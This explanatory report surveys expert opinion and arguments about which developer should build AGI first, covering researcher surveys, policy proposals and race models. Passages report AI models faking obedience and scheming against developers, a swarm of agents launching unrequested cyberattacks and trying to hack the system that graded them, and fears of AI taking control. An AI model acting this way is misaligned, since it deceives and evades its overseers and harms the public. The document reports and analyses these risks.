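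The survey came a year after some 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse images. Google decided not to renew its contract, and 59% of the researchers supported that decision while 9% opposed it. They objected mostly to weapons. Zhang and colleagues found that 58% strongly opposed other researchers in their country working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for software to help the military store and transport supplies. Nearly a third (31%) said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation took up work on lethal autonomous weapons. People who say this in a survey may not follow through, but the Google petition shows that some researchers do act on such views.

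The other big differences were over international bodies, which the researchers trusted much more than the public did. The two groups hardly differed on several of the most likely developers. Google scored 1.36 among researchers in the United States and 1.34 among the public, and the American government scored 1.11 and 1.16. Knowing more about AI evidently didn't make people trust Google more. Researchers trusted Amazon and Facebook much less than the public did.

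Researchers were also less worried than the public about competition with China. Asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 AI issues over the next ten years, they ranked the risks of US-China competition last, at 1.77 out of 3. The public rated them 2.52. Zhang and colleagues suspect the wording affected the answers, since someone could think the risks were real but doubt that companies and governments would reduce them by "managing" them.

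### Does it matter where a researcher comes from?

Researchers' average ratings of Chinese organisations differed by 0.7 to 1.2 points depending on whether they took their first degree in China or the United States. Those who took it in China gave the Chinese government 1.30, while those who took it in the United States gave it 0.14. For Tencent the averages were 1.59 and 0.54, and for the Chinese military 1.01 and 0.27. These averages are rough because they come from groups of 14 to 27 people, but the gaps are large.

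Pooling the companies gives a firmer result, based on 440 ratings by 159 people. Zhang and colleagues fitted the equation

$$\text{trust} = 0.457 + 0.707\,W + 0.831\,C - 0.437\,WC,$$

where $W$ is 1 for a Western company and 0 for a Chinese one, and $C$ is 1 for a researcher with a first degree from China and 0 for one with a first degree from the United States. Filling in the ones and zeros gives four averages:

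| First degree from | Trust in Western companies | Trust in Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.16 | 0.46 |
| China | 1.56 | 1.29 |

The researchers from Chinese universities trusted both sets of companies more. They still rated the Western ones 0.27 higher, a difference only just outside the margin of error. Researchers from American universities preferred Western companies by 0.71.

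This is poor evidence about researchers in China, because hardly any took part. Of the 66 people who rated the Chinese military, 60 worked in the United States. Most respondents with Chinese degrees had therefore probably left China, and people who emigrate to work for Western universities and companies may well like those institutions more than people who stay do.

Researchers with a first degree from a European university also trusted their own government more than the American one, rating them 1.64 and 0.87 respectively. Like Americans, researchers outside the United States distrusted their own country's military, rating it only 0.83.

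### What have surveys of researchers asked since?

No later survey appears to have repeated the trust question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest survey since then, which 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online answered in June and July 2024. The paper reports no question about who should build AGI.

They did ask whether the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, and a majority said it does. Most also wanted advanced AI models to be open source. This partly answers the question of who should be first, because a developer that publishes its model gives up much of the advantage of having built it. But the survey didn't define "open source", so respondents may have had in mind anything from published code to a freely downloadable model. In 2019, only 22% of researchers thought that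 authors must always share a trained model. The difference doesn't show that opinion changed, since someone can want models to be open in general and still allow exceptions.

About half of the researchers (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The survey can't show whether belief in inevitability leads people to stop worrying about speed or enthusiasm leads them to see AGI as certain.

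Malicious use was the most common main worry about AI among the researchers surveyed in 2024, named by 10.6%. Control by a few dominant actors was named by 3.9%, existential risk by 3.4%, and international competition or conflict by 0.2%. The last figure suggests that few researchers thought about AI mainly in terms of international rivalry, but others may still have worried about a race with China, since respondents could give only their main worry.

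AAAI surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 82% thought the public should control AGI if private companies develop it. "Public control" could mean anything from safety inspections to nationalisation, so this is not clearly a rejection of leaving AGI to companies. The finding also leaves open which public body would be in charge. If these respondents resembled the researchers of 2019, many of them would have preferred an international body to the American government.

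Seventy percent of the AAAI respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place. In the Future of Life Institute's survey that same year, 64% of the American public supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The questions differ, and a pause on research would threaten the researchers' own work. Most of the AAAI respondents (76%) also doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI, so they may have seen little need for a pause. However, according to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

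The AAAI percentages may be based on fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions about. For example, AAAI (2025) notes that only 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body, and warns of the resulting bias. People who chose the AGI questions presumably cared more about AGI than those who skipped them.

Pew Research Center compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of the American public in 2025. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the experts were more optimistic, but both groups wanted more regulation. This fits the AAAI finding, although support for regulation doesn't show which developer someone would prefer.

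### What do governance specialists say?

In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI sent a questionnaire to 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked how much the respondents agreed with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or letting outsiders audit them. On average, 85% agreed with each statement.

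All 50 statements took it for granted that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would be the ones developing AGI. None asked whether they should be. Even so, the least popular statements tell us something about how specialists viewed competition. The three with the lowest average agreement were that labs should:

- let researchers from other labs examine powerful models before release
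- not release models much more capable than any existing ones
- notify other labs before releasing powerful models

Each of the three would limit what a leading developer could do to its rivals or keep secret from them. On balance, the specialists still supported all three. 16% opposed the one about not releasing much more capable models, the most for any statement. But they were noticeably keener on precautions that a company could take by itself.

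Staff of the AI companies agreed with the statements more than academics did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. This could be because people who work closest to the technology take its dangers most seriously, or because company staff have an interest in standards that their employers already meet and smaller competitors would struggle to meet. The company staff surveyed may also have come largely from Google DeepMind. Of the 33 participants who let the centre publish their names, 11 worked there, one worked at Anthropic and none worked at OpenAI.

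The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, collected 362 responses from foreign-policy specialists between April and June 2026. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that 46% expected the ability to build the most advanced AI to remain concentrated in 2035, while 54% expected it to spread. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over.

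Brandt and Segal describe the 46% as expecting only two or three capable developers, but the answers are not that precise. Respondents moved a slider between "two to three actors" at one end and "dozens" at the other, so someone who expected eight developers could have chosen a point closer to "two to three actors".

In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that 75% of respondents expected organisations outside government to gain leverage over the state. Nearly 70% thought AI companies would gain more political leverage from the technology than any other such organisations. Many were predicting something they feared rather than expressing support for the companies, since respondents named the capture of regulators by powerful AI firms as one of their main concerns.

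CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, takes the same approach to international rules. It asks which countries would most likely have driven a binding agreement on AI if one existed by 2035. The most common answer was the United States and China together. A respondent could choose that answer because they think only those two countries have the power to bring about an agreement, while wishing that others did.

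### Polls among people who worry about AI risk

Online communities concerned with the dangers of AI have run their own polls. On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, users submitted 55 statements and voted on each other's. *Poll Results on AGI* reports that 75% agreed that a corporate or academic lab was likely to build AGI before any state did, and 18% passed, so about 7% disagreed. This is a forecast too, and someone who thinks AGI would be a catastrophe can agree with it. The statement also groups companies with universities, so the result doesn't show how many expected a company to be first.

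The poll's 74 voters cast 2,095 votes, an average of 28 each. The typical voter therefore skipped about half of the statements, so the 75% may come from far fewer than 74 people.

An informal poll on a forum for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, did ask about wishes. It offered 21 positions, from accelerating superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI. Four of them involved speeding up a lab in the United States, and voters could choose a "safer" lab or a "less safe" one. There were 39 votes:

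| Position | Share |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
| Pause now in some form | 26% |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% |
| Other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Accelerate a safer lab in the United States | 5% |

The last row represents two people. The other 37 may still have preferred a safer lab to a less safe one, because the poll put the choice of lab and the speed of development on a single scale. A person who wanted heavy regulation and also hoped the safer lab would finish first could express only one of those views. The poll also had no option for specifically accelerating a government project, an international project or a lab outside the United States.

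A second question in the same poll, with 27 votes, was about what people may do personally. Roughly 70% thought it acceptable to work at an AI company in some role, and about half of those accepted work on making the systems more capable. Some people in this community would evidently like AI development to slow down but don't object to others working at AI companies. These views are compatible if they think the companies will go ahead anyway and careful employees make the outcome a little better.

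In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting of leaders in existential risk answered a more systematic survey. It had no question about a preferred developer, but 43 of them wanted their community to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by AI itself. For many of these specialists, then, a developer that could control its AI perfectly would still be dangerous if the wrong people ran it. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who largely shared their outlook and had given them essays promoting this concern.

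### Who answers, and what do they stand to gain?

That objection applies to some degree to every survey of specialists. No complete list of AI experts exists, so someone has to decide who counts, and then the experts decide whether to reply. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, but that includes everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. A large sample doesn't correct for differences in who replies. If people who distrust the technology industry were twice as likely to reply as people who don't, an evenly split group would appear to distrust it by 67 to 33.

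Zhang and colleagues checked for this problem by looking up 446 of the people who hadn't replied. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia (80% compared with 68%) and to be doctoral students (33% compared with 20%), and they had fewer citations. These differences are too small to overturn the main results, but the check didn't compare the two groups' opinions.

Transpolitica's survey, *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, was open to anyone who felt they had something to contribute. Its organiser avoided the problem by stating that it wasn't an opinion poll, and published the best comments because the aim was to find good arguments. That is a sensible use for a self-selected group, and the polls on the two forums are also better read as sources of arguments than as measures of opinion.

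Respondents also have interests of their own. People at AI companies often hold shares that could become much more valuable if their employer develops AGI first. Academics compete with those companies for staff, computing power and influence, which gives them a reason to argue that industry has too much say and that the public should control AGI. At least three-quarters of respondents to the 2019 and 2024 surveys, and about two-thirds of respondents to AAAI's survey, worked in universities or research organisations.

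The 2019 data allow a partial test of whether employment shapes trust. Researchers in industry gave Google a trust rating of 1.25 and OpenAI 1.21, while academics gave them 1.40 and 1.55. So working in industry didn't make people more trusting of these two companies, and may have made them less so, although only 19 people in industry rated OpenAI. Industry researchers rated the US military higher than academics did (1.00 compared with 0.54), but these ratings also came from very few people. The comparison can't show whether Google's staff trusted Google more than other people did, because it groups all companies' employees together. Nobody appears to have published a survey of staff at today's leading AI companies on whether their own employer should develop AGI first.

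## What reasons do specialists give for preferring one developer?

Surveys of specialists mostly record preferences without the reasons behind them. The reasons appear in essays and policy proposals, several of them by people with a stake in the answer. Most of the arguments depend on four assumptions:

- how likely people are to lose control of AGI, whoever builds it
- how long the first developer's lead would last
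- how much the developer's values and habits affect the result
- whether rivals can verify that the others have really slowed down

Two people can share all the same values and still prefer different developers because they disagree about one of these.

### A safety-minded company

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends heavily on who builds AI and how. A developer chooses which safeguards to install, how carefully to train a model and whether to hold it back when something looks wrong. A careful company can therefore reduce the risk by taking part, especially if its rivals copy it. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top".

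Amodei gives no figures for this effect, and he is assessing his own company when he says its record supports the strategy. He also admits that leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but speeds up the whole field. In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't ahead. If so, his argument supports having a careful company near the front more strongly than it supports having that company reach AGI first.

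In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, had raised a similar suspicion in June, after Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down or pause. It notes that the company had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing days before that call, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

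The suspicion is reasonable, because limiting how fast every developer can move would tend to keep the leader in front. But in June 2026, Amodei called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for compulsory testing by outsiders and for a government power to block dangerous models, so he isn't asking people to take Anthropic's word for its safety. Anthropic has since given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. They can reveal whether the company has broken a promise, but punishing it would require a government.

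The case for preferring a careful company is strongest if care makes a large difference to the outcome. If nobody knows how to control AGI, a careful company might also lose control of it, a little later than a careless one would.

### A coalition of democracies

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, develop the technology quickly and keep advanced chips from adversaries. It would offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Under the more detailed proposal in his June 2026 essay, members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join.

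Amodei's main reason is that a lead in AI could be decisive. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that the leader might also pull further ahead by using its AI to build better AI. He most fears the Chinese Communist Party gaining this advantage. Dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI systems might not, which could make a dictatorship almost impossible to overthrow.

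Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replies in *The Hopium Wars* that an entente would almost guarantee that China races to build AGI, with both sides neglecting safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because he thinks researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so both sides would lose if either built it. Someone who thinks developers could test AGI safely in a sealed laboratory has less reason to agree.

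Amodei proposes denying China chips so that democracies can give up part of their lead to be more cautious. This works only if the export controls hold, and the American government has relaxed some of them. Dubach (2026) notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that in May 2025 the government scrapped a rule limiting the spread of AI chips. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China in return for a 25% charge. Amodei complained in January that American policymakers had largely rejected the controls he wanted.

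Democracies might also misuse the technology. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Amodei's warnings about AI-enabled tyranny with his wish to help the United States obtain such powerful technology. Amodei acknowledges the danger and ranks democracies with advanced AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party among the actors that worry him. He proposes prohibiting uses such as mass domestic surveillance and propaganda. But those limits would have to restrain a government that had the world's most powerful technology, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that officials already resist such limits.

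### A government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doesn't think a company should be in charge. In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he predicts that the American government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence". According to Dubach's summary of the plan, the leading AI companies would join a national effort, voluntarily or under compulsion, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for computing and power. The core researchers would work in a facility built to protect state secrets, and allied democracies would form a coalition around the project.

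Part of Aschenbrenner's argument is that American courts and constitutional checks have lasted for more than two centuries, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, then reinstated him within five days after about 700 employees threatened to resign.

The other argument is that Chinese spies could steal AGI from an American company. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a 12-month investigation, concludes that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. If that is right, and an American company builds AGI first, China might steal it soon afterwards. The investigators cite a government commission on relations with China that formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", although they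 warn that such a project would be hard to set up and secure.

Dubach objects to the comparison with the atomic bomb because governments could control uranium and plutonium, but thieves can copy an AI model endlessly, and its methods spread through published research. He adds that someone who really trusted old institutions would be wary of putting this much power under a single chain of command, and would prefer slower government involvement with several companies working in parallel. Aschenbrenner could reply that a slower approach is no use if AGI arrives first. But Kannegieter (2024) argues that Aschenbrenner's assumptions about how soon AGI will arrive need much more scrutiny.

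The plan also assumes that the government could control what it built. Aschenbrenner thought existing research would probably solve this problem. Dubach thinks that, of the essay's predictions, this one has held up worst, because later experiments found AI models faking obedience and scheming against their developers. Government ownership wouldn't solve the problem, and a crash programme might leave less time to solve it.

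The US government has so far left the work to companies. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord, signed by Trump and the heads of leading technology companies, that makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The companies agreed to outside audits and board oversight, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord is voluntary but leaves room for later laws.

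### The case made in China

Chinese officials usually argue for shared access to AI more than for a Chinese victory. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. On this view, no country should control such an important technology just because it got the best chips first, and poorer countries deserve a share of the benefits and a say in the rules. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%, according to the Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

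China also wants to lead. A 2017 government plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Amodei's assumption supports a defensive argument for this goal. If a country three years behind would be like swordsmen facing Marines, no Chinese government could safely accept being that far behind.

Amodei's proposals give Beijing reason to worry. He has written that a coalition of democracies could contain autocracies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that when he called for a slowdown in September 2026, he also backed restrictions on chips for China because he didn't want China to overtake the United States. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which responded by accusing him of trying to preserve American dominance and shut China out of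 AI governance.

The main objection concerns how the Chinese government already uses AI. Amodei points to its surveillance state and the repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. An international AI organisation wouldn't necessarily change that. A defender of the Chinese position could reply that every state needs limits on surveillance, and that China is more likely to respect rules it helped write. But Li's proposal was about governance and access, so it doesn't show that China would build AGI jointly with its rivals.

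### A multinational project

Some researchers want rivals to build AGI together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would support it jointly, share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else. The proposal is attractive because countries sharing one project would have less reason to hurry, and inspectors would have only one laboratory to watch.

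Supporters of this approach often compare it to CERN, but CERN does no military work and publishes its results. If an AGI laboratory published everything, anyone with enough computing power could build their own version. If it kept its methods secret, it would need the security of a weapons programme while employing people from governments that spy on one another.

A joint project's prospects would also depend on who joined. The Korea Times argues that "middle powers" should pool their resources because they want a say in AI standards but can't afford to compete alone. By its figures, however, the United States and China have 90% of computing capacity, so a project with neither would have at most 10% and almost no chance of being first. If both joined, the project would have ample computing power, but they would dominate it and each would have strong reasons to want control.

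Joint safety research would be an easier first step than creating a joint developer. The think tank IFP recommends that national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on ways to verify agreements. A multinational monopoly would also need such verification, since its members would have to be sure that nobody was running a secret rival project.

### Several developers, none of them dominant

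Another way to avoid domination is to keep several developers' systems similarly capable, so that no developer can easily impose its will on the others. Amodei gives a good argument for this, although he draws a different conclusion. In January, he wrote that only comparably powerful AI could defend a country against drones and cyberattacks directed by powerful AI. In a June essay, he added that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of the technology, so each needs checks on its power.

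He doubts that such a balance would last, because the leader could pull further ahead. Even a stable balance could leave the world divided between autocracies that can't conquer one another but can repress their own people permanently. However, rivals have often caught up quickly. Dubach points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025 after working with a fraction of the leading American companies' budgets.

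More developers also mean more chances of an accident. Suppose that each one has a 5% chance of losing control, and that these accidents are independent. With one developer the risk is 5%, but with five it is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23,$$

or 23%. The true figure would be lower if they all used similar methods and tended to fail for the same reasons. It also matters whether the developers who kept control could contain the damage. In November, Amodei argued that carefully built AI could help to defend against careless or malicious systems. That seems more plausible for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, where he thinks the attacker has the advantage.

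### Nobody, for now

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, last revised March 2025) rejects the idea that any developer should win. Aguirre wants governments to "close the gates" to AI that is smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose, and above all to superintelligence. Under his proposal, companies could still build powerful tools for medicine, research and ordinary work. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so his and Tegmark's views aren't independent of each other.

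In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that if the race continues, the winner will be AI itself, which would gradually replace people in the economy and eventually take control. He points out that governments have already limited other dangerous technologies, including nuclear weapons and the bioengineering of humans. He leaves open the possibility of going beyond the limits he proposes for AI after strong safety guarantees and a global discussion.

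Amodei objected in January that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody could make them stop. AI is also more tempting than some of the technologies on Aguirre's list, such as human cloning, which no country expects to give it power over the world. Tegmark's suicide race argument, in reply, implies that a government that believes it would lose control of AGI has a selfish reason not to build it, whatever its rivals do. But it would be hard to convince governments on both sides that the danger is real. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, so his disagreement with Aguirre is largely about the facts.

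Even two governments that agreed about the danger would need to check on each other. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares this problem to one from the Cold War. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, which they could detect from a distance, but not tests underground, which they couldn't. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks just like one where it is answering users' questions. A limit on how fast AI may improve itself would therefore be very hard to enforce.

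An agreement could instead cap the electrical power of new data centres, as Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes for the United States and China. This would be easier to monitor, because large data centres and power stations are difficult to hide. The measure is crude, and existing data centres would keep running. But if self-improving AI needs a huge expansion of computing capacity, as the proposal assumes, a cap could delay it considerably.

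### How one assumption can reverse the preference

A calculation with invented numbers shows why these specialists disagree. An American government choosing between hurrying and slowing down might score AGI controlled by an American developer at 100, AGI controlled by a Chinese developer at 40, and loss of control at 0. A Chinese version could swap the two countries.

If the United States hurries, it has a 90% chance of finishing first. If it slows down while China carries on, that falls to 60%. Assume also that slowing down halves the risk of losing control, whoever finishes first. If $p$ is the risk when the United States hurries, the expected scores are

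$$\text{hurry} = (1-p)(0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 40) = 94(1-p)$$

$$\text{slow down} = \left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right)(0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 40) = 76\left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right).$$

Hurrying scores higher than slowing down at a 10% risk (84.6 to 72.2), but lower at a 50% risk (47 to 57), with everything else unchanged. The preference reverses at about 32%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI ends humanity within 30 years at 10–20%, according to The Korea Times. His estimate is for AI in general, not one hurried project, so it doesn't settle which option is better.

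The other assumptions can reverse the result too. Each row below changes only one thing from the first row:

| Assumption | Hurry | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, with a 10% risk | 84.6 | 72.2 |
| The risk is 50% | 47.0 | 57.0 |
| A Chinese success scores 90 because its lead would be brief or its values matter less | 89.1 | 91.2 |
| China verifiably slows down too, so the United States keeps its 90% chance | 84.6 | 89.3 |

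Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is as bad as losing control of AI might score a Chinese success as 0. Slowing down unilaterally would then be worthwhile only if the risk were above 50%. This is roughly why someone can take the dangers of AI very seriously and still want the United States to hurry.

The calculation also assumes that extra time makes AI safer. If slowing down didn't reduce the risk at all, hurrying would be the better choice at every level of risk below 100%, unless China slowed down as well.

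### Who has changed their mind?

Amodei thinks that even one or two more years of research could greatly reduce the risk, though he used to doubt that extra time would help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks today's models are capable enough to learn from.

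Amodei had also come to think the danger was closer. In January, he had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". By September, he believed progress had sharply accelerated since the summer because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. A swarm of OpenAI agents had launched cyberattacks that nobody had requested and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

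Amodei's position has changed less than the headlines might suggest. He now wants AI development to go more slowly, but he still wants democracies to lead. In January he already hoped export controls would give democracies time for a little more caution. In November he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and insisted that authoritarian states must not build it first.

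Amodei's company, Anthropic, had begun to shift by June, when it suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to prepare for international limits on the pace of automated AI research, according to IFP. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's September proposal. It is unknown how many of these people had changed their minds and how many had privately agreed for years.

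President Trump first dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax", The New Indian Express reports, but by the end of September he had signed the accord on safeguards. At the White House event he still said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS. Like Amodei, he expects the winner's advantage to be enormous, but he seems much less worried that the winner could lose control.

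## Do these preferences make a race more dangerous?

Trump's belief that there will probably be no second place resembles the starting assumption of an early mathematical model of an AI race that later papers still build on. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can skimp on safety to finish sooner, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of a disaster. In this model, the more a team minds losing to a rival, the more safety it gives up.

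### How enmity lowers safety

Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. If $\mu$ is large, the most capable team usually wins, but if $\mu$ is small, a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$ and otherwise works as intended.

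Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is its "enmity". At $e = 0$ the team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if a competitor won could have high enmity without hating the competitor.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now likelier by $\varepsilon$, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

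$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{ne},$$

with a maximum of 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With two teams and $\mu = 0.5$, full enmity ($e = 1$) gives a safety level of 0.25 and a 75% risk of disaster. Halving enmity to 0.5 doubles safety to 0.5 and lowers the risk to 50%. At an enmity of 0.25 or less, both teams choose total safety. With five teams at full enmity, safety falls to 0.1.

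A strong preference about who is first therefore means high enmity. In the calculation with invented scores, the American government rated a Chinese success at 40 out of 100, which gives it an enmity of 0.6. In the two-team example, it would choose a safety level of about 0.42. If it rated a Chinese success at 90, and China rated an American success the same way, it would choose total safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams with $\mu = 0.5$:

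| What each team knows | Risk at $e = 1$ | Risk at $e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 75% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 83% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 83% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When the teams also know each other's strength, the leader has to worry about a rival close behind. Published test scores and spying might therefore add to the danger. But secrecy isn't an obvious remedy, because it makes it harder for the teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

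### What the model leaves out

In the model, every team has the same enmity and chooses only once, and there are no regulators or customers. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race with many rounds, in which unsafe teams advance faster but may suffer a setback. Only the unsafe team bears the risk in that model, so it fits a company that might lose its business after an accident better than it fits a loss of control over AGI that harms everyone.

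Armstrong and colleagues' model also leaves out safety research that improves with time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing harms this research by giving developers less time to study each generation of AI before the next arrives, and by making them less willing to stop when tests suggest that a system has become more capable than they can safely handle. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, although the paper relies partly on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's work.

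In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Weak teams do the same in the model when they know their own capability. If governments behave like these players, believing that one's country is behind could be as dangerous as badly wanting it to win. But the players weren't risking their own lives, so they may have gambled more readily than a government would.

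Companies can also race for money, without any ill will. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that share the risk of a catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the computing power each may use to make AI more capable, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%.

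The prize accounts for much of that difference. If Gan removes it first, more than 90% of the gap in risk disappears. The rest arises because each company bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. The prize's share depends on which of the two Gan removes first, and averages 65% across both orders. With a starting risk of 25%, that average falls to 44%. These numbers describe a scenario and aren't forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's judgments, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed.

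Sharing the profits might help if money is a large part of the problem. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies Armstrong and colleagues' model to agreements to share enormous profits from AI. If two companies care only about profit and the winner must give the loser a third of its profits, losing is worth half as much as winning, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.5.

Developers can also hurry without being in a race in the model's sense. AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes many people building AI very fast from a situation in which going fast is the best selfish move. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives electricity as an example. Thomas Edison perhaps won that race, but he only got rich, and today every developed country has electricity. If AI is similar, losing does little harm and developers have little reason to cut corners. The comparison fails if the first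 AGI can improve itself so quickly that nobody else catches up.

### How distrust of Google produced more rivals

OpenAI began with a preference about who should develop AI first. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. The emails are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

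Musk was most afraid of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He wrote in February 2016 that its victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, two other founders recalled his concern that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". These suspicions aren't evidence of what DeepMind intended.

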